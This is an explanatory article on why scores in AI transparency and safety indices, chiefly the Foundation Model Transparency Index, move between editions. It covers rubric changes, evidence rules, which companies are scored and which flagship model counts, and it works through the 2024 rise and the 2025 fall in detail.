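# How changing criteria affect year-to-year scores in AI safety and transparency indices

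## What can change between two editions of an index?

AI safety and transparency indices are public scorecards on which researchers and advocacy groups grade the companies that build AI. Some grade what a company discloses about its models, and others grade how it manages the risks those models pose. The publisher combines many small judgments into one number or letter per company, then repeats the process some months or a year later.

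Readers naturally compare one round of an index with the next. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a university announcement of one such round, has the comparison in its title. Usually a good deal else changes between rounds, and whether such a comparison is valid depends on those changes.

An *edition* is one published round of an index, with its own criteria, evidence date and set of developers. An *indicator* is a single item on which graders score a developer, such as whether it discloses how much computing power it used in training. The *rubric* is the full set of indicators and the rules for awarding points or grades on them.

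### Three indices and their units

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) comes from researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, on which companies build other products. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), uses 100 yes-or-no indicators: 32 on the data, labor and computing that go into a model, 33 on the model itself, and 35 on its distribution and use. Each yes earns a point, so scores run from 0 to 100. Points depend only on disclosure, so a company that reports using a lot of energy in training earns the same point as one that reports using very little.

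The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, assesses a wider range of topics. For the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024), seven outside experts reviewed public material and each company's answers to a survey. They gave each company letter grades in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an F is 0 and an A is 4.0. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+), and Mistral lowest, with 0.33 (an F). The average score across the nine companies was 1.27.

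AI Lab Watch was a one-person project. Its author listed what frontier AI companies ought to do to reduce extreme risks, sorted the items into categories such as security and internal governance, gave each a weight, and scored the companies in percentages. The first scorecard appeared in 2024 and a second replaced it in 2025.

| Index | Edition | Date | Indicators | Developers | Published average |
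|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI | 2023 (v1.0) | October 2023 | 100 | 10 | 37 of 100 |
| FMTI | 2024 (v1.1) | May 2024 | 100 | 14 | 58 of 100 |
| FMTI | 2025 | December 2025 | 100 | 13 | 41 of 100 |
| FLI | 2024 | December 2024 | 42 | 6 | company scores only |
| FLI | Summer 2025 | July 2025 | 33 | 7 | company scores only |
| FLI | Winter 2025 | December 2025 | 35 | 8 | company scores only |
| FLI | Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 37 | 9 | company scores only |
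| AI Lab Watch | First scorecard | 2024 | weighted criteria | frontier labs | company scores only |
| AI Lab Watch | Second scorecard | 2025 | weighted criteria | frontier labs | company scores only |

FLI's list of past editions dates the first one to November 2024, but the press release, *Major AI Companies Have ‘Significant Gaps’ in Safety Measures* (Hardin, 2024), is dated December 11. In the table, the count of 35 indicators for Winter 2025 comes from a newspaper article (Lee, 2025).

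Changes to an index don't always show in the column of indicator counts. FLI's count goes up and down, so readers can at least see that the index changed. The FMTI's count is 100 in every edition, but the 2025 revision left only nine indicators unchanged.

### Five ways to move a score

A company's score sometimes drops between two editions because the company changed its conduct. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found no such disclosure for the company's newer model.

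The indicators may also have changed, or the *bar*, meaning how much a developer must disclose or do to earn the point. For Llama 4, Meta disclosed the type of chip it trained on and the total hours of chip time, but not how many chips it used. That same disclosure would earn a point under an indicator that required only the type of hardware, but it earns none under the 2025 indicator, which requires both type and amount.

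The *evidence rule*, which determines what graders may count, can also change. Graders might accept only existing public documents, or they might also accept a report that the company writes for the index. The difference is large for facts that companies have no ordinary reason to publish, such as how a developer organizes the teams that build its main model. Few outsiders could find this out, but the company could easily report it. Scores can also change if companies are allowed to respond to them. In 2025 the FMTI team sent every company its provisional scores and invited corrections, and Wan and colleagues report that scores rose by 9.71 points on average as a result. Some of that gain will come from corrected grading mistakes and some from new disclosure, but readers can't tell how much came from each if they see only the final score.

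An average can change even if no company's score does, because companies enter and leave the sample. This is called the *composition effect*. The FMTI's home page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists four newcomers that year: DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. All four scored far below the previous year's average of 58, so adding them would have lowered the mean regardless of how the other nine scored. The average rises when a low scorer leaves. Inflection was among the three lowest scorers in 2023 and declined to take part in 2024, which raised the 2024 average a little.

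Finally, the graders or the weights they apply may change. This matters less for the FMTI, where two researchers score every indicator separately and then settle their disagreements. They initially disagreed on 148 of 1,000 decisions in 2023 (about 15 points per company) and 138 of 1,300 in 2025 (about 11 points per company). They resolved all of these through discussion, but a different pair of researchers might have resolved some the other way.

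The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) leaves far more to its graders. Each expert gives one grade per domain and decides how much each indicator in it should count. Three of the seven experts had not graded the first edition, so a company's grade could shift simply because a stricter grader replaced a more lenient one.

The weights in AI Lab Watch are at least explicit, and its author put the figures in a spreadsheet so that readers could try different weights. Changing them can change a lab's overall score considerably. A lab that scores 80 percent in one category and 20 percent in another gets 50 percent overall if the two count equally, and 65 percent if the first counts three times as much.

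*Rubric drift* is change in the rubric between editions. It includes revisions that the publisher announces, as well as cases where the wording stays the same but graders interpret it more strictly or more generously.

### A different model under the same name

The FMTI scores each company on a single flagship model, and that model also usually changes between editions. Of the eight developers in both the 2023 and 2024 editions, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) scored only three on the same model: AI21 Labs on Jurassic-2, Meta on Llama 2 and OpenAI on GPT-4. Anthropic had moved from Claude 2 to Claude 3 and Google from PaLM 2 to Gemini. By 2025 all nine returning developers had a new flagship.

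It is hard to tell whether the fall in Mistral's FMTI score between 2024 and 2025 shows a change in the French developer's conduct. Its 2024 flagship was Mistral 7B, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone could download. Its 2025 flagship, Medium 3, was closed. Mistral chose to keep Medium 3 closed, and the lower score reflects that choice. But a company can sell a closed model and give away an open one in the same year, and its score then depends on which one counts as the flagship. It seems fairest to read an FMTI score as a measure of how a company treated its leading product, not of the company as a whole.

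Before interpreting the fall in the 2025 average score, Wan and colleagues note that it may reflect changes in the indicators, companies, reporting mechanisms and flagship models, as well as real differences in what companies disclosed.

### A fall with no change in conduct

In a hypothetical rubric with ten indicators, a developer that satisfies six scores 60 out of 100. For the next edition, the publisher replaces several indicators and tightens others. The developer publishes exactly what it published before, but its documents now satisfy only four of the ten indicators, so its score falls 20 points to 40.

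If the developer publishes one more document between the two editions, and that document satisfies one of the new indicators, the developer meets five of the ten indicators and scores 50. Its published score falls by 10 points, from 60 to 50, even though it has become more open.

The way out is to split the change in two:

published change = (new-rubric score now − new-rubric score before) + (new-rubric score before − old-rubric score before)

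With the numbers filled in, that is −10 = (50 − 40) + (40 − 60). The developer's conduct added 10 points and the new rubric subtracted 20. The 40 is the score the developer would have received in the earlier year under the new criteria. This makes the split hard to calculate, because that score appears in neither edition unless someone regrades the old evidence.

Even when the 40 is known, the split between conduct and rubric depends on which rubric is used to measure conduct. Suppose the extra document meets none of the old criteria. The developer still scores 60 under the old rubric, so its conduct contributed nothing and the new rubric accounts for the whole 10-point fall. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two rubrics reflect different views of what is worth disclosing, and we can't determine which view is better by calculation.

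Conversely, scores will rise if a publisher drops hard indicators or accepts more kinds of evidence, and people tend to look less closely at a rise than at a drop.

### Why publishers rewrite their criteria anyway

Leaving the rubric alone is the simplest course, but there are good reasons why that rarely lasts. Bommasani and colleagues did so once for the FMTI, in 2024, when they kept all 100 indicators and the standard for each so that readers could compare the results with those of 2023.

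A publisher may change an index because some indicators no longer separate companies. In 2025 all 13 companies on the FMTI published terms of use and a log of changes to their models, so those two indicators added two points to every score and had no effect on the ranking. A publisher who wants the index to show differences between companies, or to keep pressing them for more, will want to drop such indicators or make them harder. Indicators that every company fails don't separate companies either, but there is a better case for keeping them. In 2025 no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, and that finding is worth publishing.

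Other indicators stop being useful. Some require information that turns out to be useless once companies supply it. Others require information a developer doesn't have, such as the energy use of a data center someone else owns. The technology also changes. Developers now train on large amounts of synthetic data generated by other models, and sell models that act as agents and reason through intermediate steps before answering. The 2023 rubric did not cover these developments adequately, so a company could have scored well on it in 2025 while withholding much about how its model worked.

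New law is another reason to change indicators. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the EU's AI Office has issued a template for it. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 data indicators with that template, and they expect the legal requirement to raise scores from 2026 onward. Any such rise would reflect real disclosure, but it would probably look larger than it would have on the old indicators, because the new ones cover information that companies must now publish.

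Indices outside AI change too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the United Nations revised its Human Development Index several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because academics had criticized it, and that the index remains one of the most trusted measures of its kind.

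## Why did transparency scores rise in 2024 when the indicators stayed the same?

The 2024 edition of the FMTI kept the 2023 rubric, yet the average score rose from 37 to 58 and the top score from 54 to 85. Because the rubric was the same, the rise appeared to come from changes at the companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AI companies had become more transparent within six months, and in December 2025 Wan and colleagues still called the result a clear improvement in transparency.

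The FMTI team changed how it collected evidence. In 2023 its researchers looked for the information themselves, and in 2024 they asked the developers to supply it.

### From searching to asking

For the first edition, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which led the project, counted only what developers had made public by September 15, 2023. The researchers drew up keywords for each indicator and a list of core documents for each model. They also ran Google searches restricted to the developer's own website and read the first ten results. For example, they searched openai.com for the name GPT-4 and "energy" to find out how much energy OpenAI had used to build the model. They stopped looking once they found a passage that earned the point.

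A search like this can miss a disclosure, in which case the developer loses a point it deserved. But the graders usually rounded up when a disclosure seemed worth half a point, which raised scores. Companies had two weeks to contest their scores, but they could only cite documents that were already public on the cut-off date.

For the second edition, the team invited 19 developers to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. The reports could include previously unpublished information, and the team published each one once its developer had approved it. After the first round of grading, the developers saw their scores and could dispute them during a two-month exchange that included online meetings.

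| | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 100 | the same 100 |
| Who gathered the evidence | FMTI researchers | the developer |
| What counted | documents public by September 15, 2023 | the developer's report, including new information |
| Who chose the flagship model | FMTI researchers | the developer |
| Developers scored | 10, chosen by the team | 14 of 19 invited |
| Indicators met by at least one developer | 82 | 96 |

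A developer's choice of flagship model can affect its score, because a developer with several models can submit the one it has documented best. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024) lists Microsoft's submission, for instance, as Phi-2, a small model with downloadable weights. Microsoft was new to the index that year, so its choice could affect the 2024 average but not the gains of returning developers.

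### How much the sample contributed

Eight developers appear in both editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI. All eight improved, and their average score rose from about 39 in 2023 to 58.25 in 2024, a gain that Stanford CRFM (2024) put at 19 points. The change in which developers were scored therefore accounts for only about 2 of the 21 points in the published rise.

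Almost all of that effect comes from Cohere and Inflection leaving the index. Their scores had lowered the 2023 average from 39 to 37. The six newcomers averaged close to 58, much like the returning companies, so they barely changed the 2024 average.

Participation was voluntary in 2024, and developers with little to disclose probably had the least reason to take part. Cohere and Inflection, which scored about 55 points combined in 2023, did not participate in 2024. By a rough estimate, if both had taken part and repeated their 2023 scores, the average would have been about 54 instead of 58.

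The gains were very uneven across the eight returning developers. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Hugging Face 32 and Amazon 29, which together make up 111 of the roughly 150 points that the group gained. The other five gained about 8 points each on average, so the group's average rise of 19 points overstates their gains. Their gains are also harder to interpret because three of the five (Anthropic, Google and Stability AI) had switched to a different model.

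Hugging Face's 32-point gain is also difficult to interpret because it compares models from two different collaborations. Fortune (2023) lists the company at 53 for BLOOMZ, a model from the international research collaboration BigScience. Its 2024 score of 85 was for StarCoder, which the trade publication CIO Dive attributes to BigCode, a project supported by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. The rise in the top score also compares different models, since Meta's Llama 2 had the top score of 54 in 2023 and StarCoder had the top score in 2024.

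### What developers newly disclosed

Bommasani and colleagues found that each developer's report disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were not sufficient to earn a point, and the new information raised the average score by 14.2 points.

Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, which is 7 points above the 2023 average instead of 21. This is the closest available estimate of what developers would have scored under the 2023 evidence rule. About 2 of the 7 points come from the change of sample. The other 5 or so could have several causes. Developers published some documents as part of their normal business between the two editions, most of the returning companies had a new flagship model, and some reports probably cited public documents that the researchers had overlooked in 2023.

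Some developers depended much more on new information than others. It provided about half the 2024 points of AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha (a German developer) and Writer (an American company that sells models to businesses). AI21 Labs is the most useful case because its flagship model stayed the same. Its total rose from 25 in 2023, when it earned none of the 32 points for the resources that go into a model, to 75 in 2024. If half of those 75 points came from new information, it would have scored in the high thirties without it. So perhaps 12 of the 50 points it gained came from information that was already public when it wrote its report. AI21 Labs had either published that information since September 2023, or had published it earlier and the researchers hadn't found it.

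Much of the new material was substantial. At least four companies shared previously undisclosed information about the computing power behind their flagship models, and at least four did so for each of energy use and synthetic data. Outsiders can estimate some of these quantities, but usually only roughly.

Companies' reasons for taking part also suggest that the reports made a difference. The FMTI team, quoted in CIO Dive, said some developers joined because customers had asked how transparent their products were. Others told the team that they were much more open with customers than they could be in public. A company like that already has information it can show to outsiders, and a public report lets researchers and journalists see some of what only paying customers could see before. This is a gain even if the company learned nothing new about itself.

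### Points for having nothing to report

Other points came from developers reporting that they do not do something, which the rubric allowed from the start. A developer that doesn't filter harmful content out of its training data earns the point for describing its filter by saying so. A developer that uses no data labor (human work to collect, label, clean or check training data) earns the point for labor protections by reporting that.

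Companies rarely put sentences like these in their ordinary documentation, so a search of public documents will seldom find them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, complained about this in its October 2023 critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*. BLOOMZ had lost points on seven of ten questions about user data, although it was a research release, not a service with user accounts. The FMTI team told the critics that a developer could earn such points by disclosing that it didn't store or sell user data. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to foresee every disclaimer someone might later want.

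The 2024 reports largely removed this difficulty because developers could see all 100 indicators. Some of the rise is therefore better described as a correction of 2023 scores that were too low because developers had not disclosed information they had no reason to hide.

Data labor shows how large this effect could be. The rubric has seven data labor indicators, including who employs the workers, which countries they live in and what they earn. Developers averaged 17 percent on them in 2023 and 50 percent in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues note that the 2024 figure falls to 36 percent without the developers that reported using no data labor. These percentages are consistent with three of the 14 developers reporting no data labor and earning all seven points. Together they would have earned 21 points, which adds 1.5 points to the overall average, so statements of this kind can explain only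 a small part of that average's 21-point rise.

Whether such a statement should count as openness is debatable. It gives readers some information, because a developer that used no data workers can't have underpaid them. But the developer gives up very little by making it. A company that employs thousands of annotators has to publish their wages, locations and instructions to earn the same points, and it may have strong commercial reasons not to. So the statement seems to be a genuine disclosure but a poor indication of how willing the developer is to reveal anything uncomfortable.

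Developers may have had an even easier way to earn points, but it can't have contributed much to the rise. In the 2023 paper, the team wrote that it would award a point to a developer that explicitly disclosed that it does not share the information in question, and warned that developers might exploit this. If many had done so in 2024, scores should have risen on every topic, including the most sensitive ones. But there was little progress on the copyright and license status of training data, the personal information in it, the effectiveness of safeguards, or the effects of models on the people who use them. Either developers didn't try this approach or the graders didn't accept it.

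### Documents that the first search missed

A developer could also score higher in 2024 without disclosing anything new. If it had already published the relevant facts somewhere obscure, it only needed to cite them in its report so that the graders could find them.

In the first edition, the graders marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used to train it. According to EleutherAI's critique, this information was in the model's research paper, linked at the top of the project's documentation. The critics also found extensive data documentation that had earned no credit, and warned against relying on limited keyword searches. They rescored BLOOMZ at 85 percent, against the official 53. StarCoder happened to get the same 85 percent the following year, with a report from its own developers.

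The 32-point difference may overstate what the search missed. The critics had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had. Many of their objections also concern the rubric rather than the search, such as that the model's license should have earned at least seven points that the graders withheld, and that more than ten questions made no sense for a research model. The FMTI team included research papers in its list of documents for BLOOMZ, so at least some of the errors may have come from how graders read the papers rather than from where they looked.

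The 2023 appeals provide a broader test of how much the researchers missed. Eight of the ten companies contested their scores, on an average of 8.75 indicators each. They knew their own documentation best and had good reason to point out omissions, but the appeals raised their scores by only 1.25 points on average. Companies had just two weeks to appeal, and some may not have put much effort into a new index. Hugging Face contested its score for BLOOMZ, yet EleutherAI still found apparent mistakes in it. Even so, the appeals should have raised scores more if the researchers had regularly missed a lot of material. Overlooked documents probably explain a few points of the average rise, and more for projects that publish mainly in research papers.

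### Two answers from the same indicators

How much of the rise is real depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure how much public information exists about leading AI models, most of the 19-point gain among returning developers is real. Anyone can check the public reports against the scores for each indicator in the project's online repository, Foundation Model Transparency Index.

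The gain is much smaller if the score is meant to measure how much companies disclose without being asked. The estimate of 44 points is a better measure of that, and it is only about 5 points above the 2023 figure after adjusting for the change in sample. Most of the new information became public because a university team requested it, and companies can stop answering such requests, as some did in 2025.

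The two editions used the same 100 indicators, but that was not enough to make their scores comparable. To measure the change using the same rule for what counts as evidence, the index team would have had to repeat its own search in early 2024, before reading any of the developers' reports.

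## What did the Foundation Model Transparency Index change in 2025?

The FMTI team used the same 100 indicators for the first two editions, then replaced or revised nearly all of them for 2025. Wan and colleagues count 55 of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition as completely new. The team made another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old indicators, and left nine unchanged.

### The nine unchanged indicators

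A *common indicator* is one with the same wording in two editions. It is useful because revising the rubric can't change a developer's result on it.

The index's website has a report for each company with the wording of the indicators and the notes that graders follow. Comparing Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) with Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* for 2025 confirms three common indicators, all about how the developer built the model:

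- compute hardware (the type and number of chips used in training)
- model stages (the steps in building the model)
- model objectives (the aim of each step)

A fourth is very likely the indicator that covers which model behaviors the developer permits, restricts and prohibits. Its question is identical in both years, and Wan and colleagues describe it as retained.

Whether any indicators beyond these four count as unchanged depends on how strictly one defines the term. The indicator on who owns the hardware is now called "compute provider", but the same facts satisfy it. The notes on data size now exclude data the developer acquired but never used. Wan and colleagues also describe the indicator on a developer's own products as retained, even though its wording changed. In 2024 it required a reasonable effort to describe which products depend on the model, and in 2025 it requires the top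 five.

Meta's disclosure for Llama 4 failed the compute hardware indicator because it left out the number of chips. It would have failed under the 2024 criteria too, so the new rubric did not cause the failure.

### Old and new wording

Wan and colleagues describe six design choices behind the revision: setting stricter requirements, codifying reproducibility, focusing on the largest sources, crediting developers that lack information, updating the indicators, and targeting organizational practices. The table compares the requirements for several indicators, and its last column gives the likely effect on a developer whose disclosures did not change.

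| Topic | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one | a list of the capabilities the developer optimized for in post-training | lower |
| Reproducing capability tests | results on standard benchmarks normally qualify | open-source code and prompts for all results | lower |
| Basic model properties | five separate points | one point for all five together | lower |
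| Training time | length of time | length of time and total hours of chip use | lower |
| Distribution channels | every channel the developer knows of | the top five | higher |
| Energy use | an amount | an amount and the method behind it, or a statement of what information the developer lacks and why | either |
| Training compute | one figure | two figures, one for the final training run and one that includes experiments | either |

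### Capabilities and the higher bar

Wan and colleagues made the criteria stricter because some disclosures had earned points without being useful. They give the example of a developer describing its language model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 indicator instead covers capabilities the developer worked on in post-training, the later phase of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and behaves.

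IBM earned the point in both years, but with different answers. In 2024 the graders credited its technical report for describing uses such as summarization, classification and content generation. In 2025 IBM listed five post-training targets: instruction following, reasoning, code, math and safety. The 2024 answer would not meet the 2025 criterion, because it describes what the model can do rather than what IBM trained it to do.

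Seven of the 13 companies met the new requirement. According to Wan and colleagues, the other six tended to list areas where their models are capable without making clear whether they had built in those abilities deliberately. Such lists would probably have satisfied the old indicator. If all six companies would have qualified under it, this change alone lowered the 2025 average by nearly half a point.

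The grading may have become stricter along with the wording. In 2024 IBM received the point for training compute after reporting 240 trillion operations. One of the 256 chips it used can do about that many operations in a second, so the figure was almost certainly a speed, not a total. The old notes already required a total, and the graders seem to have missed the error. In 2025 IBM reported 5.66 × 10^23 operations and explained how it arrived at the number, as the new notes require.

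### Reproducible results

The old rubric had no clear standard for whether outsiders could reproduce a developer's tests. Graders assumed a test was reproducible if the developer had used standard benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. They could also accept a good explanation of why a test was impossible to reproduce. The 2025 indicators require prompts and open-source code that let outsiders reproduce the results.

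Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities in 2025, but only AI21 Labs and IBM earned the point for making them reproducible. Many of the other ten would have had a good chance of earning it under the old rule.

The new requirement is easier to meet than it looks. IBM met it by stating that its benchmarks were open source and that anyone could rerun them with a common public testing tool. The graders accepted this because the tool includes the code and prompts. Some other companies could probably have earned the point with a similar statement, so a company that failed this indicator wasn't necessarily being secretive.

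The exact wording of an exemption can also decide whether a developer earns a point. IBM had not measured its model's risks before safety training, and it gave the same explanation for this on two neighboring indicators. It earned the point for reporting how well its mitigations (measures to reduce risk) worked, because the notes exempt a developer that does not mitigate risk "in this way". But it did not earn the point for making its tests of those mitigations reproducible, because that exemption covers only a developer that does not mitigate risk at all.

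### Five points merged into one

Merging indicators can lower a score even when the standard for disclosing each fact stays the same. In 2024, a developer could earn one point each for disclosing its model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. In 2025, it had to disclose all five to earn a single point. A company that disclosed only inputs and outputs would have earned two points in 2024 but none in 2025.

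Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all failed the merged indicator, even though the inputs and outputs of their models are public and Wan and colleagues list them in their own paper. Under the old rubric, each company would almost certainly have scored at least two points on the indicators that were merged.

Merging indicators also reduced the points a developer could earn for having nothing to report. In 2024, a developer that used no data labor could earn several points by saying so. In 2025, the team merged the indicators on that topic into three, and IBM earned all three by reporting that it had acquired no new human-generated data.

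### Changes that make points easier

Earlier editions had shown that companies disclosed nothing on some topics. The FMTI team stopped requiring complete lists, partly because of conversations with the companies. The old indicator on data sources covered all the data behind a model, while the new ones cover the top five sources of each type, such as public datasets, licensed data and synthetic data. Graders were also lenient about how a company ranked its sources.

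This concession helps a company that can't document every source, but only if it is willing to name its main suppliers. IBM was the only company to disclose the sources of its licensed data, so the concession seems to have had little effect on that topic.

The team also began to credit developers for explaining what they don't know, such as the energy use of a cloud provider's computers. In 2024 a developer had to report an amount to earn the point for energy use, but in 2025 it could instead explain what information it lacked and why. A developer could also earn a point if a contract prevented disclosure. For example, IBM earned the point for how it pays for licensed data, although it said its contract with one supplier, Webhose, prevented it from giving details.

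The case for this rule is that a developer shouldn't lose points for facts that another company holds, and that the public learns who holds them. But the rule can also give developers less reason to seek those facts. For example, the notes on data labor give the point to a developer that discloses it doesn't know the workers' pay, locations and protections, even though it could ask its contractor.

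The credit probably made a real difference to scores on usage data. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model, yet Writer earned all five points here and IBM earned four. Both sell mainly to businesses and reported that they lack key information about how customers use their models, which presumably earned them at least some of those points.

AI21 Labs published figures for its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. In 2025 it wrote instead that its cloud providers had active sustainability programs, and it earned no points for environmental impact. Referring to a provider is not enough if the developer doesn't explain what information is missing.

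Companies also received a sample answer for each indicator for the first time, and IBM followed the format of these samples in almost all of its answers. The samples must have made it easier to write an answer that earned the point, although providing them was not one of the six design choices.

### New topics and the indicators they replaced

The 2025 index added indicators on topics that had become important since 2023. They cover synthetic data, the protocols AI agents use to exchange information with other software, developers' commitments to governments, and whether users can see a reasoning model's intermediate steps.

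A developer that hasn't changed its disclosures may score poorly on the new indicators, because it wrote its documents before those indicators existed. But nine of the 13 companies earned the point for agent protocols, which they have to explain anyway if they want programmers to use their models.

The effect on the total depends as much on which indicators were removed as on which were added. The old rubric gave one point each for letting outsiders query the model at all, telling users that they are dealing with an AI system, and showing them disclaimers. IBM earned all three in 2024, and most companies with a public product could have done the same. The 2025 list has no equivalent of these easy points.

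But the team also removed difficult indicators. The old rubric had indicators on the copyright status of training data and on the personal information in it, and companies had made little progress on either in 2024. Neither topic has its own indicator in 2025. A developer that had always failed both would lose nothing from their removal and would gain if it met the indicators that replaced them.

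The last design choice was to add indicators on companies' organizational practices. These cover how a developer organizes the staff who build its model, what models and products it plans next, and what body reviews a model before deployment. The indicators vary greatly in difficulty. Nine companies disclosed a roadmap of future models or products, which is useful for marketing, but only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed an organization chart, which had to give the number or share of employees in each team. IBM reported that 26 percent of its model team worked under the director for model safety.

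All three companies that disclosed a chart had written their own reports for the index. On 59 percent of all the indicators about the resources that go into a model, only companies that had written their own reports scored points. Many of the new questions therefore disadvantage developers that decline to take part, even if their public documentation is fairly good.

### Why the list doesn't give a net effect

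The same revision can lower one company's score and raise another's, so these changes can't be added up to show that the new rubric is, say, ten points harder. A stricter indicator doesn't lower the score of a developer that already failed the old one, and an easier indicator doesn't help a developer that doesn't disclose the relevant information.

If a company sells a closed model to consumers and publishes a short technical summary with some benchmark results, it would lose points on the model's inputs and outputs, its general list of capabilities and probably reproducibility. It would gain nothing from the top-five limit if it names no data sources. A company that sells to businesses and has staff to fill in a long report could name its five main datasets, explain which facts its cloud provider holds and follow the sample answers. The revision would probably widen the gap between these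 two companies even if neither became more or less open.

Judging by their wording, the stricter changes look larger than the concessions for most developers. Only regrading old reports under the new rubric could confirm this.

On the index's home page, Stanford CRFM mentions the higher standard, the new topics and the focus on companies, but not the top-five limit or the credit for missing information. Someone who reads only the home page would therefore expect the revision just to have made points harder to earn.

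### Domain scores are not comparable either

The FMTI's three domains have kept their names, but their size and content have changed. Comparing scores within one domain, such as the resources that go into a model, therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

| Domain | Indicators in 2023 and 2024 | Indicators in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (data, labor, computing and other resources) | 32 | 34 |
| Model (properties, capabilities, risks and, from 2025, release) | 33 | 30 |
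| Downstream (use, policies and impact) | 35 | 36 |

The change in size is small and would be easy to correct with percentages, but the change in content is much harder to correct. Indicators on how a developer distributes and updates its model used to be in the downstream domain. In 2025 the team moved several of them into a new "release" category in the model domain.

The indicators moved from the downstream domain to the model domain include the change log and the terms of use. All 13 companies earned points on both, so each has two points in its model score that would previously have been in its downstream score. The release category, which also has some new indicators, averaged 69 percent, while the rest of the model domain averaged about 38 percent, so companies would look noticeably less open about their models without that category.

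The weight of some topics also changed. In 2024 the model domain had 12 indicators on limitations, risks and trustworthiness, more than a third of the domain's indicators. The team merged these into one group of five, a sixth of its new total. A developer that had been unusually open about its model's risks would get much less credit for this in 2025.

Wan and colleagues still compare domain scores between the two editions, reporting, for example, that Meta fell by 13 points in the model domain and by eight in each of the others. They warn in a footnote that the number of indicators per domain changed slightly. This understates the problem, because most of the questions also changed, so the 13-point drop can't be read as a decline on the same set of questions.

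### Who reviewed the new indicators

The FMTI team designed the indicators between January and March 2025, and outsiders reviewed them in March and April. The team did not contact companies about taking part until late April. It had therefore settled the indicators before it saw any of the 2025 reports, so it is unlikely to have shaped the indicators to produce a particular result. Companies did have some influence through the earlier conversations. Wan and colleagues partly attribute the top-five limit and the credit for missing information to those conversations, and both choices make points easier to earn.

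The index's advisory board took part in the review. Its members are the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, the law professor Daniel Ho, the political philosopher Danielle Allen, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Rumman Chowdhury, who runs a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Wan and colleagues also thank three outside reviewers of the indicators, Ben Brooks, Stephen Casper and Nathan Lambert.

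Before he was chosen, Lambert had attacked the first edition in a newsletter post, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), which shares its title with EleutherAI's critique. One of EleutherAI's main objections was that the index really measured how well a company documents a commercial product. The 2025 revision partly accepts that description, because the team now presents the index's focus on companies as a distinctive strength.

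Wan and colleagues' paper, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, doesn't estimate how many points of the fall in the average score come from the new indicators. Their timeline doesn't include testing the new indicators on the 2024 reports, although the team already had those reports when it wrote the indicators.

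## Did developers disclose less in 2025 than in 2024?

The average FMTI score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the industry lost the progress it had made the year before, but nearly two thirds of the fall comes from scoring a different set of companies. The rest comes from both new criteria and real changes in what companies publish, and the available scores only partly separate these two causes.

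### Getting the scores right

The 2025 paper is inconsistent on a few scores, giving Meta both 31 and 28 and Anthropic both 46 and 43. The higher figures are right, because they match the average that Wan and colleagues report. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the AI field, reprints the chart of all 13 scores, with Meta at 31 and Anthropic at 46. Those scores add up to 529, which gives the reported average of 40.69. With 28 and 43, the average would be 40.23.

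The paper also gives two figures for Meta's fall since 2024, 29 and 23 points. Meta's score went from 60 to 31, so 29 is correct. The 23-point fall is from 2023, when Meta scored 54. A footnote listing the companies whose scores fell leaves out AI21 Labs, which lost 9 points.

The 2024 scores don't have this problem. The 14 scores that Bommasani and colleagues chart, including 75 for AI21 Labs, total 811, for an average of 57.93. The drop between the unrounded 2024 and 2025 averages is therefore 17.2 points.

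### A different set of companies

Nine developers appear in both editions. The last column of the table comes from Stanford CRFM (2025), which lists who prepared each report.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | IBM |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | Writer |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | Amazon |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | FMTI team |
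| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | Google |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | AI21 Labs |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | OpenAI |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | Meta |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | FMTI team |
| Mean | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 | |

The average for these nine fell by 6.1 points. The other 11.1 points of the published fall are a composition effect.

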